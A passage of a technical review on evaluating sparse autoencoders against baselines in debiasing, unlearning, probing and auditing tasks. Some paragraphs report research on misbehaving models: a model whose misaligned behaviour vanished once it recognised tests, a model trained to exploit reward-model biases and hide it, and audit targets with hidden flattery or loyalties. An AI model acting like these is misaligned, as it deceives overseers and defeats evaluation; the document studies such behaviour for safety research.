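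His more serious example is a model that might be reporting either the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to accept. Collecting data that separates the two could be very hard, and no list of words would separate them. He thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in problems of this kind, and only about 35% in discovering problems that nobody expected.

Another participant in the exchange doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into creating data as they put into interpretability. The biographies support this reply, because creating the missing data by deleting a few words took little effort. They provide little evidence about the example of the model's beliefs. To support Marks's argument, SHIFT would have to succeed on a task where simple changes to the data fail. A commenter under the post suggests testing this on Amazon reviews,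 with sentiment as the unwanted signal, but warns that SHIFT may have worked on the biographies only because it amounted to word deletion, in which case both methods could fail on the reviews.

The biographies are still in use. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares a faster method of selecting SAE latents with SHIFT on the same task and finds similar or slightly better accuracy. It includes an oracle, concept bottleneck probing and a linear probe on the SAE's latents, but not word deletion. Shan and Mueller have a broader aim in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They zero latents in Gemma-2-9B to reduce stereotypes about race, gender and professions, and the model can still recognise demographic information in names. They compare two ways of finding the right latents but don't test a method without an SAE, so it is unclear whether one would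 do as well.

### What SCR leaves out

Running SCR would not show how well word deletion works, because SCR edits activations and leaves the texts intact. The word-deletion result can still be placed on SCR's scale, where 0 is the biased classifier's accuracy and 1 is the oracle's. With the accuracies in the table, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and word deletion at layer 1 would score 1.02. The second score is rough because the accuracies that define 0 and 1 come from layer 4.

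SCR also replaces the human judgment that made SHIFT interesting with a gender probe that chooses the latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which introduced this automated version, shows that the change affects scores less than one might expect. When a language model first discarded latents that did not look related to gender, the new scores correlated at 0.81 with the original ones.

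This makes SCR a reasonable substitute for SHIFT for ranking SAEs, but not for deciding whether to use one. The probe can isolate gender only with examples in which gender and profession vary separately, which SHIFT's intended user does not have. Someone with such examples could instead remove the gender direction from the activations, or label the professions and train the oracle. An SAE can therefore score high on SCR with the help of these examples, without being compared with other methods that could use them too.

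### Unlearning in 2024

SAEBench's unlearning metric comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), which compared SAEs with a finetuning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains a few layers so that text about dangerous biology produces scrambled activations, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. Both methods used WikiText and a collection of text on dangerous biology.

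Farrell and colleagues began with one latent that fired on text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect on the model's answer to a question about bats and antibiotic resistance. Setting it to about −20 made the model switch confidently to a wrong answer, with little effect on ordinary text. Clamping 10 to 20 latents could remove much of Gemma-2-2B's dangerous knowledge. For the same amount of forgetting, clamping damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but it seemed to damage the prediction of ordinary web text less. The team concluded that either SAEs or the way they are used would have to change a great deal.

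As a control, they also tried pushing the activation in the direction of a random latent, instead of the selected one, whenever the selected latent fired. This worked much less well on Gemma-2-2B but just as well on the older Gemma-2B. In the older model, the SAE may have served mainly to detect biology, and almost any large push may have been enough to spoil the answer.

### SAE methods that claim to close the gap

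Three methods from 2025 reportedly match or beat RMU. They differ in where they change the model and in what text they use to choose the change.

| Method | What it changes | Text used besides dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Weights | Usually WikiText |
| Original clamping | Activations, wherever a chosen latent fires | WikiText |
| Refusal clamp | One latent, when any chosen latent is active enough | Harmless biology |
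| Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG) | Activations, but only on prompts flagged as dangerous | WikiText |
| CRISP | Weights | Harmless biology and 20 sentences for fluency |

The refusal clamp has the weakest claim to outperforming its rival. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used it to lower Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on dangerous biology from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. But the clamp also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU left it intact. The clamp's combined score was only slightly higher, at 0.823 to RMU's 0.807, and SAEBench would exclude it for failing to keep unrelated accuracy at 99% of its original level. Khoriaty and colleagues also acknowledge that they selected latents with harmless biology text but trained RMU with WikiText, which probably favored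 the SAE on related subjects.

DSG, from *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025), has a much larger lead. It measures the share of a prompt's tokens on which at least one dangerous-biology latent fires, and clamps those latents at every token in the prompt only if that share is higher than in 95% of WikiText passages. Muhamed and colleagues chose each method's setting with a rule like SAEBench's, keeping the one with the most forgetting among those that preserved 99% of unrelated accuracy. Of the dangerous questions that the model had reliably answered before unlearning, it still got 30% right with DSG, 50% with RMU and 59% with the original clamping, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

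Much of this improvement may come from deciding when to act, which is a classification task, and linear probes usually do at least as well as latents on such tasks. The comparison does not include a method that flags prompts with a linear probe and then blocks the answer by equally crude means, so it does not show that DSG needs an SAE. The prompts were also fairly easy to tell apart, since the unrelated questions were about history, geography, computer science and ageing. A student's questions about ordinary viruses would be a harder test.

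*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) included that harder test. CRISP finetunes the model so that the chosen latents stop firing on dangerous text, while the model's activations on harmless biology text stay close to the original. The table gives accuracy on dangerous and harmless biology questions, with another finetuning method, ELM, for comparison.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, dangerous | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Gemma-2-2B, dangerous | Gemma-2-2B, harmless |
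|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 27.8% | 48.8% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 29.7% | 54.5% |

The CRISP results are the best evidence here that an SAE can help with unlearning. In Llama, CRISP beat RMU on both forgetting and retention. In Gemma, it scored two points lower than RMU on forgetting but kept almost all the harmless biology. Ashuach and colleagues tuned every method on a separate half of the questions, which makes the comparison fairer than one that picks settings by their final scores. However, CRISP differs from RMU in more than its use of latents. Running the same training on principal components or raw channels would show how much the SAE contributes.

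CRISP's overall score is a poor guide to these results because a model that has unlearned nothing can do well on it. The score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, retained knowledge and writing quality. On cybersecurity questions, the original Gemma scores 52.6, higher than the 49.0 it scores after unlearning with CRISP.

### Access to the weights

The clamping methods and DSG leave the knowledge in the model. They can work for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has the weights can leave out the SAE. CRISP and RMU change the weights, so their edits remain when someone downloads the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore compare unlearning methods by where they make the change and what information they use to select it, and warn against ranking methods together when their tests score different questions.

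DSG and CRISP report almost the same accuracy for Gemma-2-2B on dangerous biology questions after unlearning, 29.64% and 29.67%, but the two results are not directly comparable. DSG counts only questions that the model originally answered correctly in every order of the options, so the model started at 100% in that test, compared with 55% in CRISP's.

SAEBench's unlearning score would not show any of these contests, because it applies the original clamping to every SAE and reports no score for RMU. A low score may also be due more to the layer than to the SAE, since the method works best at early layers. Farrell et al. and Muhamed et al. both used layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, while SAEBench's own SAEs for that model are at layer 12. Karvonen et al. tested Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 19 and found scores close to zero at every width they tested.

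RMU is no longer the strongest competitor either. Its main weakness is relearning, in which brief further training restores the removed knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a method called MCU to RMU, which reduces how much biology and cybersecurity knowledge returns. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports a similar gain on Llama-3.2-3B from an extra training stage after RMU, with a small loss of other knowledge. Neither improvement uses an SAE. New SAE methods are also appearing, such as the contrastive SAEs of *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), but the leads that DSG and CRISP established in 2025 were over plain RMU and other methods from the same period.

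## What winning or losing to a baseline shows

SAEBench can show that one SAE is better than another, but SAEs have lost most comparisons with probes, prompts and unlearning methods. These results don't conflict, because the ranking of SAEs against each other doesn't depend on how well other methods do.

### One ranking, two competitors

Ranking SAEs against each other doesn't show whether any of them is useful. In an example with invented scores, three SAEs get 0.72, 0.76 and 0.80 on a task. If the task competitor, the best non-SAE method a practitioner would use, scores 0.70, even the worst SAE is worth using. If the competitor scores 0.95, even the best SAE is a poor choice on its own, although the SAEs' ranking is the same.

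Ranking SAEs on more metrics does not show whether to use one, because a competing method could score higher on every metric. The order of the SAEs affects the choice of tool only when the competing method's score falls among theirs. For example, if three SAEs are compared and only the best, at 0.80, scores above a competing method at 0.78, a user should choose that SAE. A competing method at 0.95 would beat all three. SAEBench's probing test looks more like the second case, because a dense linear probe is far more accurate there than the best single latent.

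A ranking still tells someone who has already decided to use an SAE, perhaps to browse a model's latents, which one to download.

Rankings of SAEs are also more informative when the gap to the competing method is known. If the best SAE scores 0.80 and the competitor 0.95, a new design that reaches 0.84 has closed about a quarter of the gap. Smith and colleagues note that practical tasks on which SAEs now lose can be used to measure their later progress, and give SAEBench's unlearning metric as an example. But SAEBench adopted that task without the competing method's score, so its users can see SAEs improve but can't tell how much of the gap remains.

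Designers can also use a ranking to debug a change. If absorption rises after they change the training loss, they learn something about that change, regardless of how a probe would score. The effect has to be fairly large, though, since Chanin found it hard to separate variants of one design even with the most reliable metric.

### The case for diagnostic tests

Karvonen and colleagues argue that no single ideal metric exists, so a range of metrics gives the best picture of an SAE. The best reason to agree is that a designer can learn very little about what to repair from a loss to a competitor. A latent may detect French badly because a narrower latent fires in its place on some French text (absorption), because the SAE has split the concept among many latents, or because the reconstruction has lost the information. Measuring absorption, probing with different numbers of latents and testing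 reconstruction help to tell these faults apart.

Matryoshka SAEs show the benefit of measuring absorption as well as reconstruction, because reconstruction scores alone would have hidden their large improvement on absorption. Smith and colleagues, who are much more pessimistic about SAEs, call this an optimistic sign. They recommend more work on finding the cause of a known fault and checking that a change has reduced it.

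Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that their supervised metrics cover only concepts with reliable labels, so they cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents. Automated scores may miss what a researcher learns from studying latents by hand. Both limits apply equally to comparisons with linear probes, so neither is a reason to prefer one kind of test.

However, Karvonen and colleagues also want to judge SAEs by "properties that practitioners actually care about". Practitioners care whether a tool beats the one they already have, so by that standard a suite needs to compare SAEs with other methods as well as run diagnostics on them.

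### The case for real tasks

Nobody can check SAEs against a language model's true features. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore argue that if SAEs improve our understanding of models, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake.

Sam Marks defends a similar view in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. He worries that an interpretability result may be illusory, or true but unimportant. His example of an illusion is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Researchers got equally convincing maps from a network with random weights, so the technique may have been doing little more than finding edges.

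That experiment was a null control. Marks thinks such controls are valuable, but researchers tend to invent them late, many only after someone has made a new kind of claim. A practical task can expose an illusion that nobody has thought to test for, because an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it.

Marks asks for a "fair fight" between techniques. The goal must be stated without reference to interpretability, as in "make the model more honest" rather than "find the circuit for honesty". The competing methods must be able to use the same resources. A technique that uses data about honesty should therefore be compared with finetuning on those data, putting some of them in the prompt, and simply telling the model to be honest. The technique should also beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one its inventors know of. Marks learned this from SHIFT, after deleting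 gendered words turned out to be a strong baseline.

He distinguishes a fair fight from a "no holds barred" contest, in which competing methods may also use newly collected data. He says SHIFT would lose the second kind because someone could write biographies of male nurses and female professors. He thinks a fair fight is usually enough to show that an insight is real. But it excludes collecting more data, which is the most obvious alternative for a user who can do so.

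Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached its view partly because it regretted how it had studied SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but the team couldn't tell what a somewhat smaller error meant for what an SAE could do. It learned much more from trying SAEs on probing and unlearning.

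The team's later example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Before its release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests dropped to zero, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did not beat it, and comparing SAEs only with each other would not have shown this.

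Real tasks can also mislead. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception. Smith and colleagues add that a method may succeed for a different reason than its inventors expected. Beating a competitor is therefore good evidence that a method works on the task, but weaker evidence that its inventors are right about why it works.

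### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Marks and the DeepMind authors disagreed in an online exchange about what it meant that SAE probes had detected harmful intent less well than a dense probe. But Marks and Nanda, who jointly supervised SAEBench, both want comparisons with strong baselines.

Nanda took the experiment as a test of whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. Marks replied that even an SAE that did both perfectly might not give better sparse probes. He thought the experiment instead tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is.

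A little algebra supports him. Suppose that a perfect SAE writes an activation as

x = Σ_i z_i d_i

where z_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction, of length one. A dense probe with weights w then computes

w · x = Σ_i z_i (w · d_i)

so it is already a weighted sum of every feature's strength. To read feature j, the probe can set w = d_j, which gives

d_j · x = z_j + Σ_{i≠j} z_i (d_i · d_j)

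The last term is interference from other active features, which a perfect latent would avoid. But in 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions have cosines of about 0.02. With 80 other features active at similar strengths, the interference would typically be about 0.02 × √80, or roughly a fifth of the signal, and training the probe can reduce it. Features with related directions would interfere more. A perfect SAE would also require fewer labels, because its user needs them only to choose a latent and a threshold, whereas the dense probe has to learn 2,304 weights. This advantage shrinks as more labels become available.

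A dense probe has an advantage when the labels don't quite match any feature of the model. Suppose a model has a feature for dangerous requests that agrees with the labels for harmful intent on 95% of prompts. A latent that matched this feature perfectly would be wrong on the other 5%, while a dense probe could use other features to correct some of those errors.

Both groups of critics accept that even an ideal SAE might not beat ordinary probes by much. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even the model's true representations might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing, and suggest testing this on models trained on board games, where the features are known. Smith and colleagues say they are now less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. A probe can learn noise, accidental cues or the real signal. Their probes had enough data to ignore noise,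 so the result depended on distinguishing the real signal from accidental cues. An SAE may have a clean latent for an accidental cue, such as a question mark, just as easily as for the real signal.

Marks would accept a test in which a person uses their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use. Smith and colleagues had in effect done part of this when they used latents to clean their data.

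Nanda answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs on practical grounds. He would have been content with a result slightly worse than the probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Nanda is right about usefulness, since a user who wants to detect harmful requests should choose the probe, whatever a perfect SAE might have done. But as Marks rightly argues, losing to the probe does not by itself show that the SAEs describe the model badly. The best evidence of a fault in the SAEs comes from the dense probes that Smith and colleagues trained on the reconstructions. Compared with probes trained on the original activations, their AUC was about 0.001 lower on the training prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones, whereas a perfect SAE would have caused no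 drop.

### How much several losses add up to

Nanda also said that this experiment was only one of the reasons he changed his mind. SAEs had failed on several practical tasks, researchers kept finding faults in them, and the few successes seemed contrived or concerned discovery. In one success, which Smith and colleagues consider niche, an SAE was used to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they win.

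The strength of this argument depends on how often a generally useful SAE would lose to a baseline on the tasks that people chose. Suppose, for illustration, that it would lose 50% of these comparisons and that an SAE of little general use would lose 90%. Each loss then multiplies the odds against general usefulness by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and four independent losses multiply them by about 10. If a generally useful SAE would instead lose 85%, four independent losses multiply the odds by only about 1.3. The real comparisons were not independent, since several shared SAEs and researchers.

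In these terms, when Marks complains that people chose the wrong tasks, he is claiming that the true figure is closer to 85% than to 50%. In *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he predicts that interpretability will rarely win where people can easily observe a problem in a model's behaviour and collect data to correct it. He expects it to do better where such data are hard to get. For example, if every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital rather than the disease. Collecting data that separate the two might mean moving sick patients.

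This is a reasonable explanation of why SAEs lost at probing and steering, but it doesn't show that they win at other tasks. It would be more convincing if SAEs beat strong baselines on several tasks like the X-ray one.

### When the baseline is also interpretability

Marks thinks a strong baseline may show that the task was easier than people thought, which makes an SAE's earlier success on it less impressive. Marks also thinks it may show that ordinary methods solve more problems than expected, which reduces the need for interpretability. Arthur Conmy, another of the DeepMind authors, agreed with most of this and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole.

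The balance between the two depends partly on whether the baseline counts as interpretability. Marks defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. He therefore excludes a probe used only as a classifier, even though it reads the model's activations. He is more willing to count a probe if someone examines its direction to learn what it responds to.

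The same probe can be used as a classifier or as an interpretability method. Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression can sort human text from ChatGPT's without anyone understanding the model, but examining what the probe responded to could have exposed the flaw in their data. Marks says that when a probe matches an SAE at finding such flaws, credit mostly shifts from SAEs to another interpretability method. When a probe only classifies better, he thinks people should conclude that they need interpretability less for that task.

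The distinction is useful for deciding how much research to devote to interpretability, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing a tool. Some cases are also hard to classify. For example, the direction that reduced Claude's awareness of tests came from inside the model, but making it required only a pair of prompts and very little understanding of how the model works. The DeepMind team says its own broader programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that the label is unimportant.

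Semantic search is a clearer case because it doesn't use the audited model's activations. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the systems that score AI answers have certain biases, to exploit those biases and never to admit it. The model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and auditors had to find out what connected them. SAEs could help, but semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline for examining the model's training data. Marks takes this almost entirely as evidence that people need interpretability less than he had thought. That conclusion holds for auditors who can see the training data, as a model's developer can, but others could not run the search.

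A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), tested auditing without that help. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% when it could also have a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

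The agent always had its chat tools, so AuditBench measures roughly how much each added tool helps beyond chat alone. The result applies to one agent and one way of presenting latents, taken from 50 general prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced good evidence did not always help, because the agent sometimes failed to use them or could not separate the evidence from noise. A better agent might get more from the same SAE.

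### Concepts that nobody has chosen yet

A serious objection to most of these comparisons is that they start with a concept someone has already chosen and labelled, so they don't test discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs tend to lose when a concept is the input to a task and do well when it is the output. For example, researchers used an SAE to find which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers they attract, and got more statistically significant hypotheses than with language-model prompting, topic models or word counts. An unreliable latent does less harm here, because a researcher can check the hypothesis directly against the headlines. However, SAEs don't always do well at discovery. In *AuditBench* the concept was also unknown, and SAEs helped little. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an agent that needs no training found more important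 concepts in passages than SAEs did, partly because its descriptions were more specific. A suite without discovery tasks can therefore show whether SAEs are better or worse than other methods at handling concepts that people supply, but not whether they are useful for finding new ones.

### Which conclusions each result permits

Beating a stronger baseline does not imply beating every weaker one. An SAE could outperform every competing method on a task and still do no better than a null control, such as an SAE with frozen random directions. It would still be a good tool, but its success would not show that learning the directions mattered. The table's interpretations hold only if each difference is larger than the noise in the metric.

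| Outcome | Conclusion it permits | Conclusion if the SAE loses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Beats only other SAEs | This is the best of the tested SAEs on this metric. Whether anyone should use it remains unknown. | Another SAE is better on this metric. |
| Beats null controls | Training the part that the control randomised improved the score. The SAE may still have missed the model's features. | The score is not evidence of learning in that part. |
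| Beats reference representations | For this use, its latents are better units than the neurons, channels or principal components tested. | The latents are no improvement on units that cost almost nothing. |
| Beats task competitors | It is the better tool for this task, for users with the same data and access. It need not have recovered the model's features. | Those users should choose the competitor, unless adding the SAE to it helps. The SAE may still describe the model well or help with other tasks. |

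## How external baselines could be built into a suite

Most of the comparisons in that table already exist. SAEBench runs principal components, raw channels and an oracle probe, and separate studies have tried frozen SAEs, masks on raw channels and specialised unlearning methods. But these studies used different models, data and rules, so their results aren't directly comparable. A suite could run all of these comparisons on the same tasks, including each kind of comparator where it applies.

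### Comparators for each metric

An asterisk marks a comparator that SAEBench already runs or publishes. A dagger marks one that a separate study has tried on the same kind of test. Unmarked entries are proposals.

| Metric | Null control | Reference representation | Task competitor | Skyline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | SAE with a frozen decoder† | Principal components, limited to the SAE's L0 | Other compression methods at the same L0 | The untouched model* |
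| Automated interpretability | SAE with a frozen encoder†; SAE on a random model* | Neurons, raw channels and principal components* | None on this score | Artificial units with a known rule |
| Probing | SAE with a frozen encoder† | Raw channels and principal components* | Dense linear probe*; prompting | Dense probe with many more labels |
| Absorption | None | None | None | Perfect SAE on synthetic data |
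| RAVEL | SAE with a frozen decoder† | Mask on raw channels†; principal components* | Supervised directions*; a prompt that states the changed fact | Non-linear supervised methods† |
| Unlearning | Push in a random direction† | Principal components*; raw channels | RMU† and its successors; a linear probe that blocks dangerous prompts | Guessing on dangerous questions, with no other loss |
| SCR | SAE with a shuffled decoder† | Principal components* | Deletion of gendered words†; removal of the gender direction | Oracle probe* |
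| TPP | SAE with a shuffled decoder† | Principal components* | Removal of each class's probe direction | None |

A null control has to randomise the part of the SAE that the metric uses. Probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder. RAVEL, SCR and TPP also use the decoder, so a frozen or shuffled decoder is a meaningful control for them.

Automated interpretability has no skyline, or upper bound on the achievable score, so nobody knows how much of a latent's lost score comes from the judge's errors. A suite could measure this with artificial units that follow a written rule, such as "fires on the names of months". The judge would get the rule as the description, and its accuracy would show how well a perfectly described latent can score. The rules should range from single words to broad themes, because single-word latents are easy to describe even in a model with random weights.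 A language model that reads texts and reports patterns has no latents to describe, so the suite would need a separate discovery task to test it.

For RAVEL, the supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues call a skyline is also a competing method for the task, and the charts should show it as one.

SCR needs a different fix, because zeroing a fixed number of latents can penalise a good SAE. A suite could keep the debiasing task, let each method decide how much to remove, and score the final classifier's accuracy on its worst group. One version of the task would supply balanced examples, and another would supply only the biased biographies and the information that gender is the problem. Word deletion could serve as a baseline in both. A suite would lose little by dropping TPP, because damaging a dentist probe has no practical use and Chanin found the metric unreliable.

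Absorption should have no external baseline, because it is a side effect of training for sparsity. Principal components involve no such training, and a prompt has no latents. Even a frozen decoder would probably get a bad score for a reason unrelated to absorption. SAEBench's default settings count as absorbing any other active latent that points even slightly along the probe direction, and about half of random directions do.

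Researchers need to calibrate the absorption metric on synthetic data with known families of features. A perfect SAE should show no absorption on this data. Researchers could then make copies of that SAE in which a general latent fails to fire on 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens where a narrower one fires, and check that the score rises with the failure rate.

### Scoring outputs instead of latents

Neither a prompt nor a finetuned model fits SAEBench's encode-and-decode interface. The simplest solution is to split the suite in two. Diagnostic tests such as absorption would keep the present interface, while practical tasks would look only at what a method produces. For each practical task, the suite would:

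1. give every method the same task description, labelled examples and access to the model
2. let the method prepare in its own way
3. send it the test inputs and collect its outputs
4. compute the score from those outputs alone

To find French documents, for example, the SAE method would choose latents and fit a small classifier to them. The dense probe would fit its weights to the whole activation, and the prompting method would try several wordings on the validation examples. Each would return one number per test document, and the same few lines of code would score all three. The existing k-sparse probing code could serve as the SAE method with little change.

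Editing tasks would work the same way, except that the output would be the edited model's answers. To make the model place Paris in Japan, an SAE method would copy latents, a supervised method would copy learned directions and a prompt would state the new fact. The suite would then test all three versions of the model on which country Paris is in and which language people speak there.

AxBench already scores prompting, finetuning and SAEs together in this way. Prompting and finetuning have no steering strength to choose, so Wu and colleagues scored one answer per test instruction from each, giving both as many observations as the activation methods.

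Some users cannot use every method, even if all the methods are scored on the same metric. The suite should therefore report whether each method needs access to the text, the activations or the weights, and whether its effect persists when someone downloads the model.

### Rules of fair entry

Every method should have the same labels, including any used to choose a latent, name it or set its strength. These are easy to overlook when the SAE itself trained without labels. AxBench's SAE-A method followed this rule. A suite should also repeat each task with different numbers of labels, perhaps 10, 100 and 4,000, because an SAE should be most likely to beat a dense probe when labels are scarce.

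Equal tuning is harder to define. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each baseline, but ten settings cover a method with one hyperparameter much better than they cover XGBoost, which had eight. For SAEs, choosing the width, L0, layer and number of latents should also count as tuning. A suite could give each method the same computing time and publish every setting tried.

In SAEBench's RAVEL test, Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAE's mask for two passes through the data and the supervised method for ten, because the supervised method had more parameters to train. They judged by eye when it had converged. This unequal training does no harm if the supervised method serves only as a skyline, or upper reference point. But when the two methods are competing, both should train until the same automatic rule stops them.

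A suite should give every method the same tokens but allow each to pool them differently, because no single way of pooling suits both latents and raw activations. SAEBench averages over tokens because this gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the maximum, but a dense probe might do better with attention pooling.

Researchers should make all these choices for each method on validation data and run it on the test data only once. When the test data deliberately differ from the training data, such as when a method is trained on English texts and tested on French ones, ordinary validation data are a poor guide to test performance. In those cases, the suite could require researchers to fix each method's settings beforehand using other datasets.

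A suite should also report the cost of pretraining. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, which would cost $24 at $2 an hour. A language model can write AxBench's training examples for less than a cent per concept, so an SAE that replaced those examples would have to be used for at least 2,400 concepts before it saved money. That number is far smaller if people must write the labels, and zero for someone who downloads an SAE that others paid to train. A suite can disclose these costs so that readers can do the calculation for their own case, but equalising them would be artificial.

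### What to report

For a set of practical tasks, a suite should report the average marginal gain from adding the SAE as its main result. It could measure this gain with the quiver procedure, extended to include a classifier that takes both latents and raw activations.

To measure how much lucky validation scores alone lower the result, the suite could instead add the same number of probes on frozen-encoder SAEs. If these probes lower the result by 0.002 and the probes on trained SAEs leave it unchanged, the trained latents contributed something, but too little for a user to notice.

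The average gain should be reported with an interval. One simple method is to draw as many tasks as the list contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and recompute the average gain. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages from thousands of such draws. Tasks from one source, such as several professions from the same set of biographies, should be drawn or left out together because their errors are related.

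Separate training runs also matter because the training seed can determine which of several similar SAEs ranks first. Karvonen and colleagues require their metrics to be deterministic, which helps other people reproduce a score. But fixing the seed does not make the score more accurate, and it hides the noise from anyone who runs the test once.

### One gap, worked through

Korznikov and colleagues report that their trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.721 on one-latent probing and the version with a frozen decoder scored 0.692. The gap of 0.029 is smaller than Chanin's minimum reliable difference for this test, 0.035, so by that rule the trained SAE has not clearly beaten the control.

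That threshold is only a guide, however. It comes from five runs of the test on one Gemma Scope SAE, where the standard deviation was 0.009. On the three other SAEs that Chanin tested, the standard deviation was 0.003, 0.004 and 0.006, which would put the threshold between 0.012 and 0.024, low enough for the same gap to pass. Even for the original SAE, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, because the estimate comes from only five runs.

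The threshold also applies to single runs, whereas 0.721 and 0.692 are averages over three seeds. Averaging three runs of the test would lower the threshold to about 0.020. But the threshold covers only noise in the test, and differences between training runs seem to matter more here. Across the three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the control.

It is better to use those figures directly. The standard error of the gap is

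√(0.026²/3 + 0.014²/3) = 0.017

With so few seeds, a 95% interval extends about 3.1 standard errors either way, so the gap is 0.029 ± 0.054. The control might be two points better than the trained SAE or eight points worse. The data therefore show neither that the trained SAE is better nor that the control matches it. To show a match, researchers would have to choose the largest gap they consider unimportant, say 0.02, and find that the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02.

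If the averages and standard deviations stayed the same, about six seeds per SAE would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. Researchers would need about ten seeds per SAE for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

The table adds the frozen encoder, which is the better control for probing, and two comparators from SAEBench's results for the same layer and tasks.

| Comparator | Score | Trained SAE's lead | 95% interval |
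|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | +0.029 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | +0.083 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Best raw channel | 0.65 | +0.07 | not available |
| Dense linear probe | 0.95 | −0.23 | not available |

Three seeds are enough to show that training improved the latents relative to the frozen encoder. The last two rows come from separate runs, so their second decimal place is unreliable, but the gap to the dense probe is too large for noise to plausibly explain. The SAE's score of 0.721 would not show either result without these baselines.

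### Running costs

Karvonen and colleagues timed the suite at 110 minutes per SAE, including 45 for RAVEL, plus 152 minutes of set-up for each model and layer. Their text also gives lower totals of 65 and 107 minutes, which leave out RAVEL. According to PyPI, the current version adds the larger and more reliable probing test, which takes only five more minutes per SAE and 25 more of set-up.

Most external baselines don't depend on the SAE. A dense probe, a mask on raw channels or a prompt needs testing once for each model and layer, and every later SAE can reuse the result. With N SAEs and B baselines, and the generous assumption that each baseline takes as long as an SAE,

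minutes = 152 + 110 × (N + B)

SAEBench's collection has 126 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. At about 1.85 hours each, testing them all would take about 233 hours, and five baselines would add nine hours, or 4%. For a designer who tests one new method at six levels of sparsity with three seeds each, the baselines would add about a quarter to the testing time. The designer could avoid that extra time by downloading the stored baseline results.

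Some competing methods would take longer than an SAE, particularly those that finetune the model. Tuning them fairly would multiply that time, and repeating them with several seeds would add more, but a suite would have to do this only once per model and could then reuse the results.

Null controls take the most compute, because each control has to match the design, width and sparsity of the SAE it tests. Using three frozen controls with three seeds each means training nine more SAEs. At 12 hours each on an A100, these take 108 hours for a single level of sparsity, compared with 36 hours for three copies of the new SAE. Training the controls for six levels would take 648 hours.

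The two damaged SAEs that Chanin tested take almost no compute to make. Shuffling a decoder requires no training, and the version with random weights requires only a firing threshold, which took 20,000 tokens to set. A suite could run these two controls for every SAE and run the frozen controls only at one typical level of sparsity.

### The existing checklist for null controls

In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues recommend a four-step protocol for anyone who wants to use standard metrics as evidence that a new SAE has learned meaningful features:

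1. Train all three frozen controls alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Test them on every metric that supports the claim.
3. Use several seeds where feasible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without a single verdict of pass or fail.

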